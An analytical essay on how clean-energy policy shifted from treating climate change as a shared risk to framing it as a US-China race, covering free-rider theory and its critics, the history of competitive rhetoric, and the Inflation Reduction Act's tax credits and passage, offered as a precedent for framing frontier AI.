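# Clean energy competition with China as a precedent for recasting a shared risk as rivalry

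## Climate change as a shared risk: emissions, free riding and its critics

Climate change, the long-term warming of the planet, comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide (CO2) to the atmosphere. Since international negotiations began around 1990, governments have mostly framed it as a shared risk, a danger that threatens all countries and calls for joint action. In the 2010s and 2020s, politicians and analysts, above all in the United States, increasingly framed it as a rivalry, a contest with China over solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles that one country must win. A single speech can contain both framings, but they lead to different judgements. If a new Chinese factory makes batteries cheaper everywhere, someone worried about a shared risk would welcome it, while an American worried about losing to China would see it as a defeat.

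The change also matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), which people describe both as a danger to everyone and as a race with China. Clean energy offers more than a decade of evidence on what follows when people recast a shared risk as a race. Whether to expect rivalry to help at all depends on why countries have cut their emissions so little, and scholars disagree about the reasons.

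### Why a tonne of CO2 is everyone's problem

CO2 stays in the air long enough to spread around the globe, so a tonne emitted in Ohio warms Lagos and Shanghai as much as a tonne emitted in Guangdong. The damage a country suffers therefore depends on the combined emissions of all countries, which is the starting point of the model in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022). *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels for the year, or 43.3 billion including deforestation and other changes in land use. A country that cut 100 million tonnes a year would lower that total by about a quarter of one percent.

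Economists call such damage an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in it. A government can tax or forbid the harmful action within its borders, but no one has that power over the whole world. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this difficulty to legal authority lying with national governments, which leaves the world's citizens unable to make binding decisions together. A stable climate is also a global public good. *Climate Action in the Age of Great Power Rivalry* (Moore 2024) explains that it benefits every country and that no country can be shut out of it, even one that paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others while enjoying the result.

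Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to cut emissions. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut costs the country making it 3 units and prevents 2 units of damage in each country. In each cell below, A's net gain comes first and B's second.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

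If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A loses 1 by cutting and gets 0 by not cutting. A does better by not cutting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 each. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each gains more by leaving the cuts to others.

Real governments choose how much to cut, and the model of Schmidt and colleagues allows for that. Everyone in the world enjoys a benefit b(A) from the total cut A, while each person in country i bears a cost c(aᵢ) that depends on that country's own cut per head. A government that cares only about its own population Pᵢ keeps cutting until

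Pᵢ × b′(A) = c′(aᵢ),

which means until the cost of one more tonne equals what that tonne is worth to its own citizens. A government that cared about everybody would put the population of the whole world in place of Pᵢ. So a free-riding government still does something. It does roughly its own people's share of what it should, and for most countries that share is tiny.

A treaty does not easily solve free riding, because joining one is also voluntary. In the standard model of climate treaties, which the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994, only a few countries join because each does better by staying out while the members cut emissions. The fewest join when cooperation would bring the largest gains. Schmidt and colleagues reworked the model for countries with unequal populations and found that at most two would join.

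Negotiators have tried two ways around the free-rider problem. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries but none for developing countries, including China. American support for it ended in 2001, as BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* recounts, and *Climate Change and Collective Action* (2008) blames the protocol's flaws on unresolved collective-action problems. A 2014 deal between the United States and China made possible the Paris Agreement of 2015, which dropped negotiated targets and let each government write its own pledge. Governments report publicly on their pledges and are supposed to raise them over time, but the only penalty for falling short is embarrassment. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a University of Chicago working paper, estimates that if every government met its Paris pledge, global net greenhouse-gas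 emissions would be 12 to 24 percent lower in 2030 and 38 to 54 percent lower in 2050 than forecast without the pledges.

### The case that free riding is the wrong diagnosis

For decades most scholars took weak climate policy as proof of free riding. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials and other insiders, and concluded that the evidence was thin for such an influential theory. In their account, the main conflict is within each country. Climate policy takes money and jobs from some groups and gives them to others, and whether a government acts depends mostly on which groups are stronger. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty against free riding is in force.

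They also make a more modest claim that is harder to dismiss, which is that much of the evidence for free riding fits a domestic political fight equally well. If a government refuses to tax coal and cites Chinese emissions as the reason, outside observers can't tell whether it is free riding or protecting its coal companies and using China as an excuse.

Noah Gordon, climate columnist of IP Quarterly, gives examples that favour the domestic reading. Texas generates more renewable electricity than California, which he attributes to executives who saw money in wind turbines, not to political devotion to the Paris Agreement. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, China did not scale back its plans for clean energy. When President Biden promised $11.4 billion in climate finance for poorer countries, Congress approved $1 billion, because its members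 answer to voters at home. Gordon also cites the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, who see climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil rigs, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal houses. Hale's *Catalytic cooperation* (2018) had already disputed the treatment of climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who share a pasture ruin it because each grazes too many animals.

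People close to the negotiations seem to agree. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which Kornek and co-authors questioned experts from the UN climate convention and the UN's climate science panel. The experts ranked opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, as the most important obstacle. They called free riding "extremely" or "very" important less often than most of the other obstacles.

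### The reply, and what the evidence supports

The main published objection is that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. They took the theory of free riding to imply that countries will copy one another's policies and do nothing without a treaty. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, argue that standard models imply neither. The equation above supports their argument. A government that follows it makes some cuts even without a treaty, and if each extra tonne of cuts is worth less as the total grows, it should cut *more* when other countries cut less. On that reading, China's behaviour after 2017 is compatible with free riding but does not settle whether free riding explains it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintained their position.

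In 2022, Schmidt and colleagues looked for a pattern that the standard model predicts. If governments count only the damage to their own citizens, a country with more people should set a higher carbon price (a charge on each tonne of CO2), because more of the benefit stays at home. The US price should be about 33 times Sweden's. The table below compares actual 2020 prices, averaged over all of a country's emissions, with the prices that pure free riding would produce if $100 a tonne were right for a world of 7.8 billion people and every tonne did equal damage. The $100 is an illustrative assumption.

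| Country | Population in 2020 | Price under pure free riding | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | $4.20 | $0.73 |
| Japan | 126 million | $1.60 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | $0.13 | $67.40 |

The order is the opposite of what was predicted. Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant link between population and carbon price (the slope was −0.22 with a p-value of 0.49, so chance could easily produce it). The result was the same when they left out China and India, and when they looked only at Europe. Among countries that do have a carbon price, they still found no significant link after allowing for income, quality of government, reliance on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

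This test is better than the earlier ones, and its results count against the simplest version of the theory. Its one large gap is that it counts only carbon prices, so a government that cuts emissions through subsidies or efficiency standards appears inactive in the data. This matters for the United States and China, whose competition over clean energy has run largely through subsidies.

The evidence that free riding still limits how far countries go in cutting emissions comes mostly from surveys. *Climate Change Policy Preferences and Foreign State Behavior* reports experiments with 3,464 people in Switzerland. Respondents who learned that important emitters were missing their targets became less willing to raise the Swiss targets or even to meet the existing ones. The drop was especially strong among people who already disliked climate policy or felt that it cost them a lot. Beiser-McGrath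 and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, found a milder effect in China and the United States, where news of cuts abroad raised support for action at home but news of rising emissions abroad did not necessarily lower it. Both studies measure survey responses, which governments may ignore.

The relative size of countries' pledges is limited evidence that they influenced one another. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* calculates that the rest of the world pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 times the American cuts under the Paris Agreement, and suggests that American policy can lead to cuts elsewhere. But the United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's emissions, so the ratio would be about seven even if every country had pledged the same percentage cut with no regard to the others.

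Most plausibly, domestic politics largely decides whether a government starts cutting emissions, and free riding makes it harder to go further, since each extra step costs more and opponents can always point to countries that are doing less. The two obstacles also reinforce each other. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* notes that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers. When their lobbying succeeds in many countries at once, the outcome is the bottom right cell of the payoff table.

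### What rivalry could change

If the main obstacle is the distribution of gains and losses at home, an argument for policies that create domestic winners can help. A subsidy for a battery plant gives its owners, workers and local politicians a reason to defend the policy later. Talk of beating China may win votes for the subsidy from people who would not support spending on the climate. Whether the talk is accurate matters little as long as the plant gets built.

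Calling climate change a race does not by itself remove the incentive to free ride. In the payoff table, a country that cuts emissions is still 1 unit worse off than if it had not, whatever the other country does. Rivalry can help only by adding a private benefit for countries that cut. Suppose a country that cuts also gains 2 units from selling clean technology or needing less imported oil. Cutting now leaves it 1 unit better off, whatever the other does, so both countries cut without a treaty. (Whether both can gain this benefit at once depends on the kind of contest they are in.) Gordon makes the same point with herders who share a pasture: one breeds a sheep that eats half as much grass and sells it to his neighbours for profit.

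As Gordon also says, the rewards of competition come from adding low-carbon energy. Leaving coal and oil in the ground makes nobody directly richer or more powerful, so that part of the problem still requires an agreement among countries. Rivalry may make such an agreement less likely. Moore expects it to reduce the chance of deep cooperation between the largest emitters even where it speeds up investment.

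Rivalry "helped", then, if it made global emissions lower than they would otherwise have been. A new law or factory is at most a step towards that. The measure has to be global because a cut in one country does not help the climate if the same emissions reappear in another. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the rivalry. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026 and attributes this to both the growth of solar and wind power and the conflict in Iran, which disrupted energy supplies. To estimate how much of that solar growth would have happened if nobody in Washington or Beijing had spoken of a race, one has to assume what governments and companies would have done instead.

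## How clean energy came to be described as a contest with China

American leaders described clean energy as a race long before most of them treated China as their country's main adversary. In February 2009, Barack Obama told Congress that the country that harnessed clean, renewable energy would lead the 21st century. Legal Planet's *President Obama's Remarks on Energy Tonight* (2009) reproduces the passage, which credits China with the largest effort in history to make an economy energy efficient. But China was only one of several rivals he named, and he also complained that the United States had fallen behind Germany and Japan in making solar panels and that American hybrid cars would run on Korean batteries.

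### Early warnings, 2009 to 2013

In November 2009 two American think tanks, the Breakthrough Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published *Rising Tigers, Sleeping Giant*. In it, Atkinson, Shellenberger and colleagues (2009) calculated that the governments of China, Japan and South Korea would invest $509 billion in clean technology between 2009 and 2013, against $172 billion in the United States. They argued that countries which built these industries early would produce more cheaply, through scale and experience, and that suppliers and investors would cluster around their factories, making it hard for latecomers to catch up. They considered a carbon price necessary but too weak to regain the lead, and called for large, direct public investment. They cited the space race as a precedent, in which the United States put a man on the moon twelve years after the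 Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957.

The comparison was rougher than the totals suggest. China's part of the sum, $397 billion, matches $220 billion, half of a ten-year plan worth at least $440 billion, plus $177 billion in stimulus money, some of it for railways and public transport. The American total assumed that Congress would pass a climate bill, but the Senate never passed one. A witness still cited the report in July 2010 before the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, and said that the race was on and the United States was behind.

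The race also gave Obama an argument for people who did not accept climate science. In his 2010 State of the Union address, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's website, he defended clean-energy incentives "even if you doubt the evidence", because the nation that led in clean energy would lead the global economy. That November his energy secretary, Steven Chu, called China's success a new "Sputnik Moment". The Department of Energy's summary of his speech lists high-speed trains, supercomputers and more efficient coal plants alongside wind, solar and nuclear power as fields in which America risked falling behind, so Chu was measuring technological leadership rather than emissions. He also described China's rapid building as a testing ground that offered chances for scientific partnership.

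By January 2011, Obama had dropped climate change from the State of the Union address. CleanTechnica's *Obama State of the Union Address 2011* quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh, who thought people might remember the speech as the moment the White House "stopped working on climate" and turned to energy. A year later, ThinkProgress reported, Obama conceded that Congress was probably too divided for a comprehensive climate plan and asked for clean-energy tax credits instead. In 2013, according to pv magazine (2013), he called for research spending on a scale not seen since the height of the Space Race. Talk of a race seems to have taken the place of the failed climate bill. It probably did not win many votes, since Obama was still asking Congress for the money four years after his first warning.

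### From several rivals to one

After 2017 overall relations with China became more hostile. President Trump's administration taxed Chinese imports, denied visas to Chinese researchers and prepared to leave the Paris Agreement. By mid-2020 federal climate cooperation with China had largely shut down, as the journalist Scott Tong recounts in the Wilson Center's *Harvesting Ill Will*. Leading Democrats were also moving away from cooperation. In 2019 Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who had served under Obama and would later work in Joe Biden's White House, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the era of engagement with China was over and described competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved".

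Some energy analysts wondered whether this hostility could be useful. Tong quotes Sarah Ladislaw of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who spoke of "a space race in the climate space" and asked whether China hawks, who favour confronting Beijing, could have a climate strategy that mattered globally. *Race to the Top*, which she and Nikos Tsafos published at CSIS in July 2020, advised the United States to rebuild its own energy competitiveness first and then encourage countries to compete to do better.

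Ladislaw gave her reasons in a 2021 CSIS essay, *Productive Competition*. With the Paris Agreement in force, the main task had shifted from negotiating to delivering what governments had pledged. The earlier plan had been to link carbon markets across borders and let integrated supply chains bring costs down, but each government was now trying to get as much domestic business as it could from its climate spending. Since countries would compete anyway, she wanted the United States to challenge China to be the first to reach net-zero emissions (adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes) and to become the world's top supplier of clean energy.

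The race she described still required a good deal of cooperation. She wanted scientists to keep working across borders, and she proposed a climate waiver at the World Trade Organization that would let countries subsidise and protect clean-energy industries that helped them meet their pledges. Tong warned about the cost. He calculated that converting the American electricity system to clean sources would take about 4 percent of the federal budget every year for twenty years, roughly the share NASA received in 1966.

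*Rising Tigers* had counted Japan and South Korea among the countries beating America. In 2022, The National Interest's *Is America Ready for Great Power Energy Competition?* called for something like "a clean energy arms race" with China, with Japan and South Korea as America's partners. The essay acknowledges that the three allies still compete in solar panels and electric vehicles, which suggests that security policy now mattered more than lost sales in deciding who counted as a rival.

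### Both framings in the Biden administration

As a candidate in 2020, Biden spoke of a "competition for the future against China" and proposed investing $2 trillion in his climate plan over four years. In office, his officials spoke of both cooperation and competition, sometimes within the same week. On 15 and 16 April 2021 his climate envoy, John Kerry, met his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, in Shanghai, and the two released a joint statement on cooperation, according to ICAS, a research institute on US-China relations. On 19 April Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in a speech in Maryland that it was difficult to imagine the United States winning its long-term competition with China without leading the "renewable energy revolution", and that the country was falling behind. Quartz later quoted the passage as evidence that both governments saw the energy transition as a contest.

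The same speech also treated climate change as a shared risk. In a published extract, Blinken (2021) called the consequences of failure "cataclysmic" and proposed that America partner with other countries to make the necessary changes. But according to The Japan Times (2021), he also said that other countries could not use progress on climate as a "chip" to excuse bad behaviour elsewhere.

The Biden administration continued to describe China as both a rival and a necessary partner on climate. In May 2022 Blinken called China the most serious long-term challenge to the international order, but still described it as integral to solving problems such as climate change (USIP, 2022). Late that year The Wire China observed that the administration had promoted its main climate policies on the premise that America must "outcompete China". Zakaria (2021), in *Can we compete with China and also save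 the planet?*, had already called the tension between the two aims the central dilemma of US foreign policy.

### The argument for rivalry

Advocates of describing clean energy as a contest with China began with what could win votes in Congress. Ladislaw thought that competitiveness, particularly against China, was the last subject on which both parties agreed. Kelly Sims Gallagher, a professor of energy policy at Tufts University, told Tong that the wish to depend less on China could give politicians cover for industrial policy, which had never been popular in the United States. Her example was A123, a battery company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Obama administration supported it with federal loans, but the American electric-vehicle industry, its natural customer, had too little support. A123 went bankrupt, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought its assets.

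Describing clean energy as a rivalry also offered countries a gain, whereas climate policy had usually required sacrifice. *The National Interest* argued that all governments may share an interest in lower emissions but not in binding limits, which can hurt their own economies. Governments would want to build and sell clean-energy systems anyway, it said. Colgan and Miller (2022), in *The rewards of rivalry*, expected other countries to benefit too, because Washington and Beijing would outbid each other for their allegiance, as Washington and Moscow had in the Cold War. They added that superpowers can become obsessed with a rival's influence, and cited Vietnam.

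The most combative version of the argument concerned whether China could be trusted. In *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, Erickson and Collins (2021) wrote that anyone who asked Beijing for climate cooperation would have to make concessions first and would get little in return. They noted that China's coal-fired capacity grew by about 30 gigawatts in 2020 while the rest of the world's shrank by 17, and that China had nearly 200 more gigawatts planned or under construction. They proposed pressure that would not depend on Chinese promises, rather than the race to build that Ladislaw had imagined. A coalition of industrialised countries would tax goods according to the emissions released in making them, so that Chinese exporters lost sales until China burned less coal.

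Geall, Peters and colleagues (2021) answered in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?* that the United States could not solve the problem by picking a fight. Erickson and Collins replied that competition would also secure the bipartisan support America needed to remain a reliable climate leader.

Their coal figures justify doubts about Chinese promises, but they do not show that a tax would change Chinese policy. The plan also relies on trust among allies instead of trust in Beijing, and that trust was limited. According to *The National Interest*, Japanese and South Korean experts pointed out in unofficial talks with American experts that China was their countries' largest trading partner, and the South Koreans thought their own government was less willing than Japan's to support assertive trade measures.

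### The objections

Critics feared that governments competing over clean industries would protect their own and slow the spread of the technology. Ladislaw herself expected policies to promote domestic manufacturing to run into trade barriers. The danger was serious because it had taken several countries to make solar and wind power cheap. Jonas Nahm, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, described the sequence to Tong: American universities produced start-ups, German companies supplied production expertise and factory equipment, and Chinese companies worked out how to manufacture at scale. According to Gallagher, trade in clean technology grew by 259 percent in the first decade of the 2000s, more than twice as fast as trade in manufactured goods overall. Nahm saw no way to replicate China's skills quickly enough, and said that if the United States and China spent ten years arguing,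 "we will lose Florida".

Critics also objected that a contest changes what counts as success. *The Wire China* warned that when each side measures itself against the other, the consequences for the climate could be disastrous. If early leaders keep their markets, as *Rising Tigers* argued, each new Chinese factory looks like a lasting American loss. Ladislaw's version avoids some of this problem because both countries can reach net zero, while only one can be the top supplier.

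One objection was that rivalry ties climate policy to every other dispute with China, and events bore this objection out soonest. Responsible Statecraft's *Biden, climate change, and China* argued in February 2021 that a coalition to contain China was at odds with Biden's climate goals. Kerry insisted that climate was a "standalone issue", but Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, had already answered that climate cooperation was "closely linked with bilateral relations as a whole". Other disputes soon affected the materials used for clean energy. ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Approach Climate Diplomacy with China?* describes American limits on a solar-panel component over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and Chinese plans to restrict rare earths, which wind turbines need, to punish American arms makers.

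Both camps used Beijing's position as evidence. To critics it meant that hostility would cost the world Chinese cooperation. Erickson and Collins concluded that cooperation had always been a bargaining tool and that America should stop paying for it. The disagreement turns on how much the talks achieved in the first place, and on how China responds to pressure. The Quincy Institute's *Sanctions are no climate fix* expects outside pressure to unite the Communist Party leadership, state energy companies and coal-dependent local governments in ways that make the climate crisis worse. It also recalls the oil embargo of the 1970s, which by its account led only Denmark to invest in wind turbines. (France answered the same shock with nuclear reactors, so insecurity can also favour low-carbon energy.)

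### How Europe and China described it

European governments competed for the same industries, but their best-known measure, the European Union's planned carbon border tax, was aimed at free riding. As Tong described it in 2020, the tax would fall on goods from any country that lagged on climate policy, including the United States. Frans Timmermans, the EU official in charge of its climate programme, reportedly avoided discussing either the tax or human rights in a video call with a Chinese vice-premier in February 2021. Erickson and Collins cited the call as proof that Chinese pressure was working. In Britain, Chatham House's *Climate politics* (2021) described great-power rivalry as a force for climate action, but also raised the question of when populations would demand change out of self-preservation.

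The Chinese government spoke officially of cooperation. Its five-year plan of March 2021 called on the country to "constructively participate in and lead" international climate work. China's industrial policy was more competitive. *Quartz* quotes a 2017 Chinese energy strategy which said that new energy sources lacked obvious competitive advantages and that global energy governance was changing fast. *Quartz* infers that Beijing meant to acquire those advantages. In his half of Dong and Gordon's *Should the United States, Australia and like-minded allies cooperate or compete with China*, Noah Gordon lists cleaner city air, less imported fuel and control of mineral supply chains as the main aims of Chinese climate policy, and describes lower emissions as a welcome by-product.

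Chinese writers continued to reject the American framing after 2022. In *Climate not a contest for China, US*, Xue (2025), a dean at Tsinghua University, replied in the state-owned China Daily to a New York Times column that said Trump's cuts to clean-energy support would benefit China. Xue complained that Americans use China as a "rhetorical device" to get things done at home. He granted that the tactic can create political momentum for a while, but said that it also spreads the false idea that the two countries are adversaries on every front. He preferred the image of a relay race, in which progress counts wherever it begins. "There is no scoreboard," he wrote, only rising temperatures. That is true of the climate, but a Chinese battery maker can still gain sales when its American competitors lose their subsidies.

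## The Inflation Reduction Act: a climate law built and sold as industrial competition

Most of the American subsidies at stake in that exchange came from the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which became law on 16 August 2022. It put $369 billion towards climate and energy security, according to *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of H.R. 5376* (Biden, 2022). It worked mainly through tax credits, which a household or company subtracts from the tax it owes, and it set no general price on carbon.

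Some of the credits paid people to use clean technology, regardless of who made it, while others paid companies to make it in the United States. The credit for buyers of electric cars was meant to do both. It also contained the law's first foreign-entity rules, which deny a tax credit when suppliers or owners have ties to China or certain other states. The table lists the most relevant credits by section number in the tax code.

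| Credit | Who received it | Rule about origin | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean electricity (45Y and 48E) | Owners of power plants and storage | None, but a bonus for American equipment | Cuts emissions |
| Commercial vehicles (45W) | Businesses, including leasing companies | No foreign-entity rule | Cuts emissions |
| New cars (30D) | Private buyers | Assembly in North America, battery quotas, foreign-entity rule | Cuts emissions and moves supply chains |
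| Manufacturing (45X) | Makers of batteries, panels and other parts | Production in the United States, under any owner | Moves supply chains |

### Credits for clean power

The Inflation Reduction Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117–169*, 2022) let owners of clean power plants that started up after 2024 choose between two tax credits. Section 45Y paid 1.5 cents, in 1992 prices, for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Section 48E paid 30 percent of the cost of building the plant, and also covered batteries that store power for the grid. Owners of large plants got these rates only if they paid the wages usual in the area and employed apprentices. Otherwise the credits fell to 0.3 cents and 6 percent.

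A solar farm built entirely from Chinese panels could earn the full credit under section 45Y. Using American equipment added a domestic-content bonus worth a tenth of the credit. To qualify, the steel and iron had to come from the United States, as did at least 40 percent of the manufactured parts by cost, rising to 55 percent for plants begun after 2026. The bonus came to 0.15 cents a kilowatt-hour, whereas meeting the wage and apprenticeship rules was worth 1.2 cents. Section 45Y therefore offered developers eight times as much for meeting its labour standards as for buying American. Another bonus of a tenth went to plants in places that had lost coal mines or depended on fossil fuel jobs.

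The phase-out also shows that Congress designed the power credits around emissions. It would begin only after 2032 or the year in which emissions from American power plants fell to a quarter of their 2022 level, whichever came later. Plants begun in the following year would still get the full credit, those begun a year later would get 75 percent, those begun the year after that would get 50 percent, and later plants would get nothing. If emissions fell slowly, the credits could have run for decades.

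Cities, rural electric cooperatives and other bodies that pay no income tax faced a stricter rule, which made buying American close to a requirement for them instead of just a way to earn a bonus. They could take the credit as cash, but if a plant lacked enough American equipment, section 45Y generally cut the payment to 90 percent of the credit for construction begun in 2024, 85 percent for 2025 and zero after that. Congress made an exception where American products were unavailable or would raise construction costs by more than 25 percent.

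### Credits for factories

Section 45X paid manufacturers for what they produced and sold. Under the United States Code's *Advanced manufacturing production credit* (2022), a company earned $35 per kilowatt-hour of capacity for battery cells, $10 per kilowatt-hour for battery modules, which are groups of connected cells, and 7 cents per watt for solar panels. Companies that processed minerals such as lithium or graphite received 10 percent of their production costs. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the same rates for battery cells and solar panels and notes that goods made from recycled materials also qualified.

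Consider a plant that makes 30 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, or 30 million kilowatt-hours. If it sells all of them as finished modules containing its own cells, it earns

30,000,000 × ($35 + $10) = $1.35 billion a year.

Cells account for $1.05 billion of this and modules for the other $300 million. At 75 kilowatt-hours per car, the plant could supply 400,000 cars a year, and its owner would collect $3,375 for each, on top of anything the buyer received.

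Under the law as passed, the credit paid the full rate on goods sold through 2029, 75 percent of it in 2030, 50 percent in 2031, 25 percent in 2032 and nothing after that. The exception was critical minerals, which kept the full rate with no end date. The example plant would have earned about $1.01 billion in 2030, $675 million in 2031 and $338 million in 2032. If it had run at full output from the start of 2026, it would have collected about $7.4 billion in total. A plant that opened in 2033 would have received nothing for its batteries, so companies had a strong reason to build quickly.

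These dates had no link to emissions, and the credit did not depend on how anyone used the battery or whether it stayed in the country. A new American plant could cut emissions indirectly by making batteries cheaper or more plentiful. But China already produced most of the world's battery components, and to the extent that American batteries replaced Chinese ones, the credit shifted where batteries were made without changing emissions much.

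Section 45X did not bar Chinese owners either. A Chinese company could build a battery plant in Michigan and collect the same $45 a kilowatt-hour as an American competitor. The credit was therefore better suited to bringing jobs and factories to the United States than to weakening Chinese companies.

### The car credit and its conditions

The United States already had a tax credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars, and the IRA changed it in opposite directions. Congress removed the limit on how many cars per manufacturer could qualify, which made Tesla and General Motors cars eligible again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*. It also extended the credit to the end of 2032 and let buyers transfer it to the dealer for an immediate discount. These changes made electric cars easier to sell.

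At the same time, Congress imposed new conditions, some of which had little to do with China. Couples with incomes above $300,000 could not claim the credit, and neither could anyone who bought a saloon car priced above $55,000 or a van, pickup or sport utility vehicle above $80,000. The car also had to undergo final assembly in North America. That rule took effect on the day Biden signed the law, according to a guide from San José State University, while most of the other changes waited until 2023. (Biden told the audience at the signing that the cars had to be made in America, but a car from a Mexican or Canadian factory could qualify too.)

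Congress then split the $7,500 into halves, each tied to the battery. A buyer got $3,750 if a minimum share of the battery's critical minerals, by value, was mined or processed in the United States or a country with which it had a free trade agreement, or recycled in North America. The other $3,750 depended on the share of the battery's components, also by value, made or assembled in North America.

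| Year | Minimum share of minerals | Minimum share of components |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 50% |
| 2024 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 60% | 60% |
| 2026 | 70% | 70% |
| 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| 2028 | 80% | 90% |
| 2029 and later | 80% | 100% |

These quotas favoured North America and, for minerals, America's free trade partners. They also excluded friendly countries, including European Union members, whose governments objected.

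The foreign-entity rules targeted China more directly. From 2024 a car lost the whole credit if its battery contained any component from a "foreign entity of concern", and from 2025 the same applied to critical minerals. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Entity of Concern Requirements in the Section 30D Clean Vehicle Credit* (2024) explains that the term covers companies under significant influence from the governments of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. China mattered most of the four because at the time it made 65 percent of the world's battery components for electric vehicles and refined about two-thirds of the nickel, lithium and cobalt that went into the batteries.

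Congress let the tax authorities decide how much Chinese influence was too much. Campaigners for electric vehicles wanted a high ownership threshold, and supporters of domestic manufacturing wanted a low one. The final rules of May 2024 excluded any company that did the relevant work in China, and any company elsewhere in which the Chinese state held at least 25 percent of the shares, votes or board seats. A privately owned Chinese company could still supply minerals from a third country. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service concluded that the world's largest nickel producer and largest cobalt miner, both private Chinese companies, would escape the ban. The rules reduced dependence on China's territory and government more than on private Chinese companies.

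### Whether the China argument passed the law

Each party held 50 seats in the Senate in 2022. Most bills needed 60 votes to end debate, but Democrats used reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that requires only a simple majority. This let them pass a bill without Republican votes as long as every Democrat supported it. The House had passed a much larger bill, Build Back Better, in November 2021, but it stalled in the Senate because Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, opposed it.

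On 27 July 2022 Manchin announced that he would vote for a smaller bill under a new name. His statement, reproduced in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (2022), opens with inflation and the national debt, then turns to corporate taxes. Later, he calls dependence on supply chains from "countries who hate America" a clear and present danger. He complains that the Biden administration was relying on President Xi of China for critical minerals, and says he will not vote for policies that increase such dependence.

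Manchin clearly cared about China, but that does not explain why he changed his mind in July. Two weeks earlier he had refused to support the climate and tax provisions, according to *Inflation Reduction Act*, a Senate speech by the Texas Republican Cornyn (2022) the day after the deal was announced. Manchin had given inflation as his reason. America's dependence on Chinese minerals had not changed in those two weeks. MNI's *Manchin Speaks On Inflation Reduction Act* reports that when he defended the deal on local radio, he stressed that the bill now contained about $400 billion of investment instead of $3.5 trillion. He had told his staff to remove anything that might cause inflation, and he said the bill recognised fossil energy as "a major driving force". Party leaders had also promised him a separate bill to speed up permits for pipelines and power lines.

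Manchin's refusal to vote for greater dependence on foreign suppliers probably affected the law's contents. Subsidies for electric cars without sourcing rules would have sent public money to Chinese battery suppliers, which seems inconsistent with his statement. Without the China argument, he might have rejected the car credit or insisted on a smaller one. It is less likely that he would have rejected the whole law, since most of the reasons he gave did not concern China. But public statements do not always reveal a politician's real motives, and in a Senate this evenly divided, even a minor motive could have been decisive.

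The China argument did not win over any Republicans. The Senate passed the IRA by 51 votes to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2022). That same summer, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with votes from both parties. The $280 billion package was for scientific research and for factories that make semiconductors, the chips that run computers, cars and missiles.

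| | CHIPS and Science Act | Inflation Reduction Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 64–33 | 51–50 |
| Republican senators in favour | 17 | 0 |
| House vote | 243–187 | 220–207 |
| Republican representatives in favour | 24 | 0 |

EY's *Senate passes $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill, 64-33, aimed at keeping US competitive* (2022) and PBS's *House passes bill to boost U.S. chip production* (2022) presented the chips law as a way to compete with China. Cornyn, who had introduced an early version in 2020, gave a speech calling it part of a "China competitiveness bill" and attacking the IRA for its taxes, price controls on medicines, "Green New Deal climate policies" and subsidies for wealthy buyers of electric cars. He did not discuss whether the IRA would help America compete with China.

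Republican leaders put the chips bill at risk to stop the climate and tax bill. Cornyn recalled that his party had refused to move the chips bill forward while Democrats were preparing the other bill, and relented only after private assurances that the climate and tax provisions were dead. Manchin announced his deal about four hours after the Senate passed the chips bill. House Republican leaders then urged their members to vote against the chips bill, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*. These leaders put their opposition to taxes and climate spending ahead of an explicit plan to compete with China.

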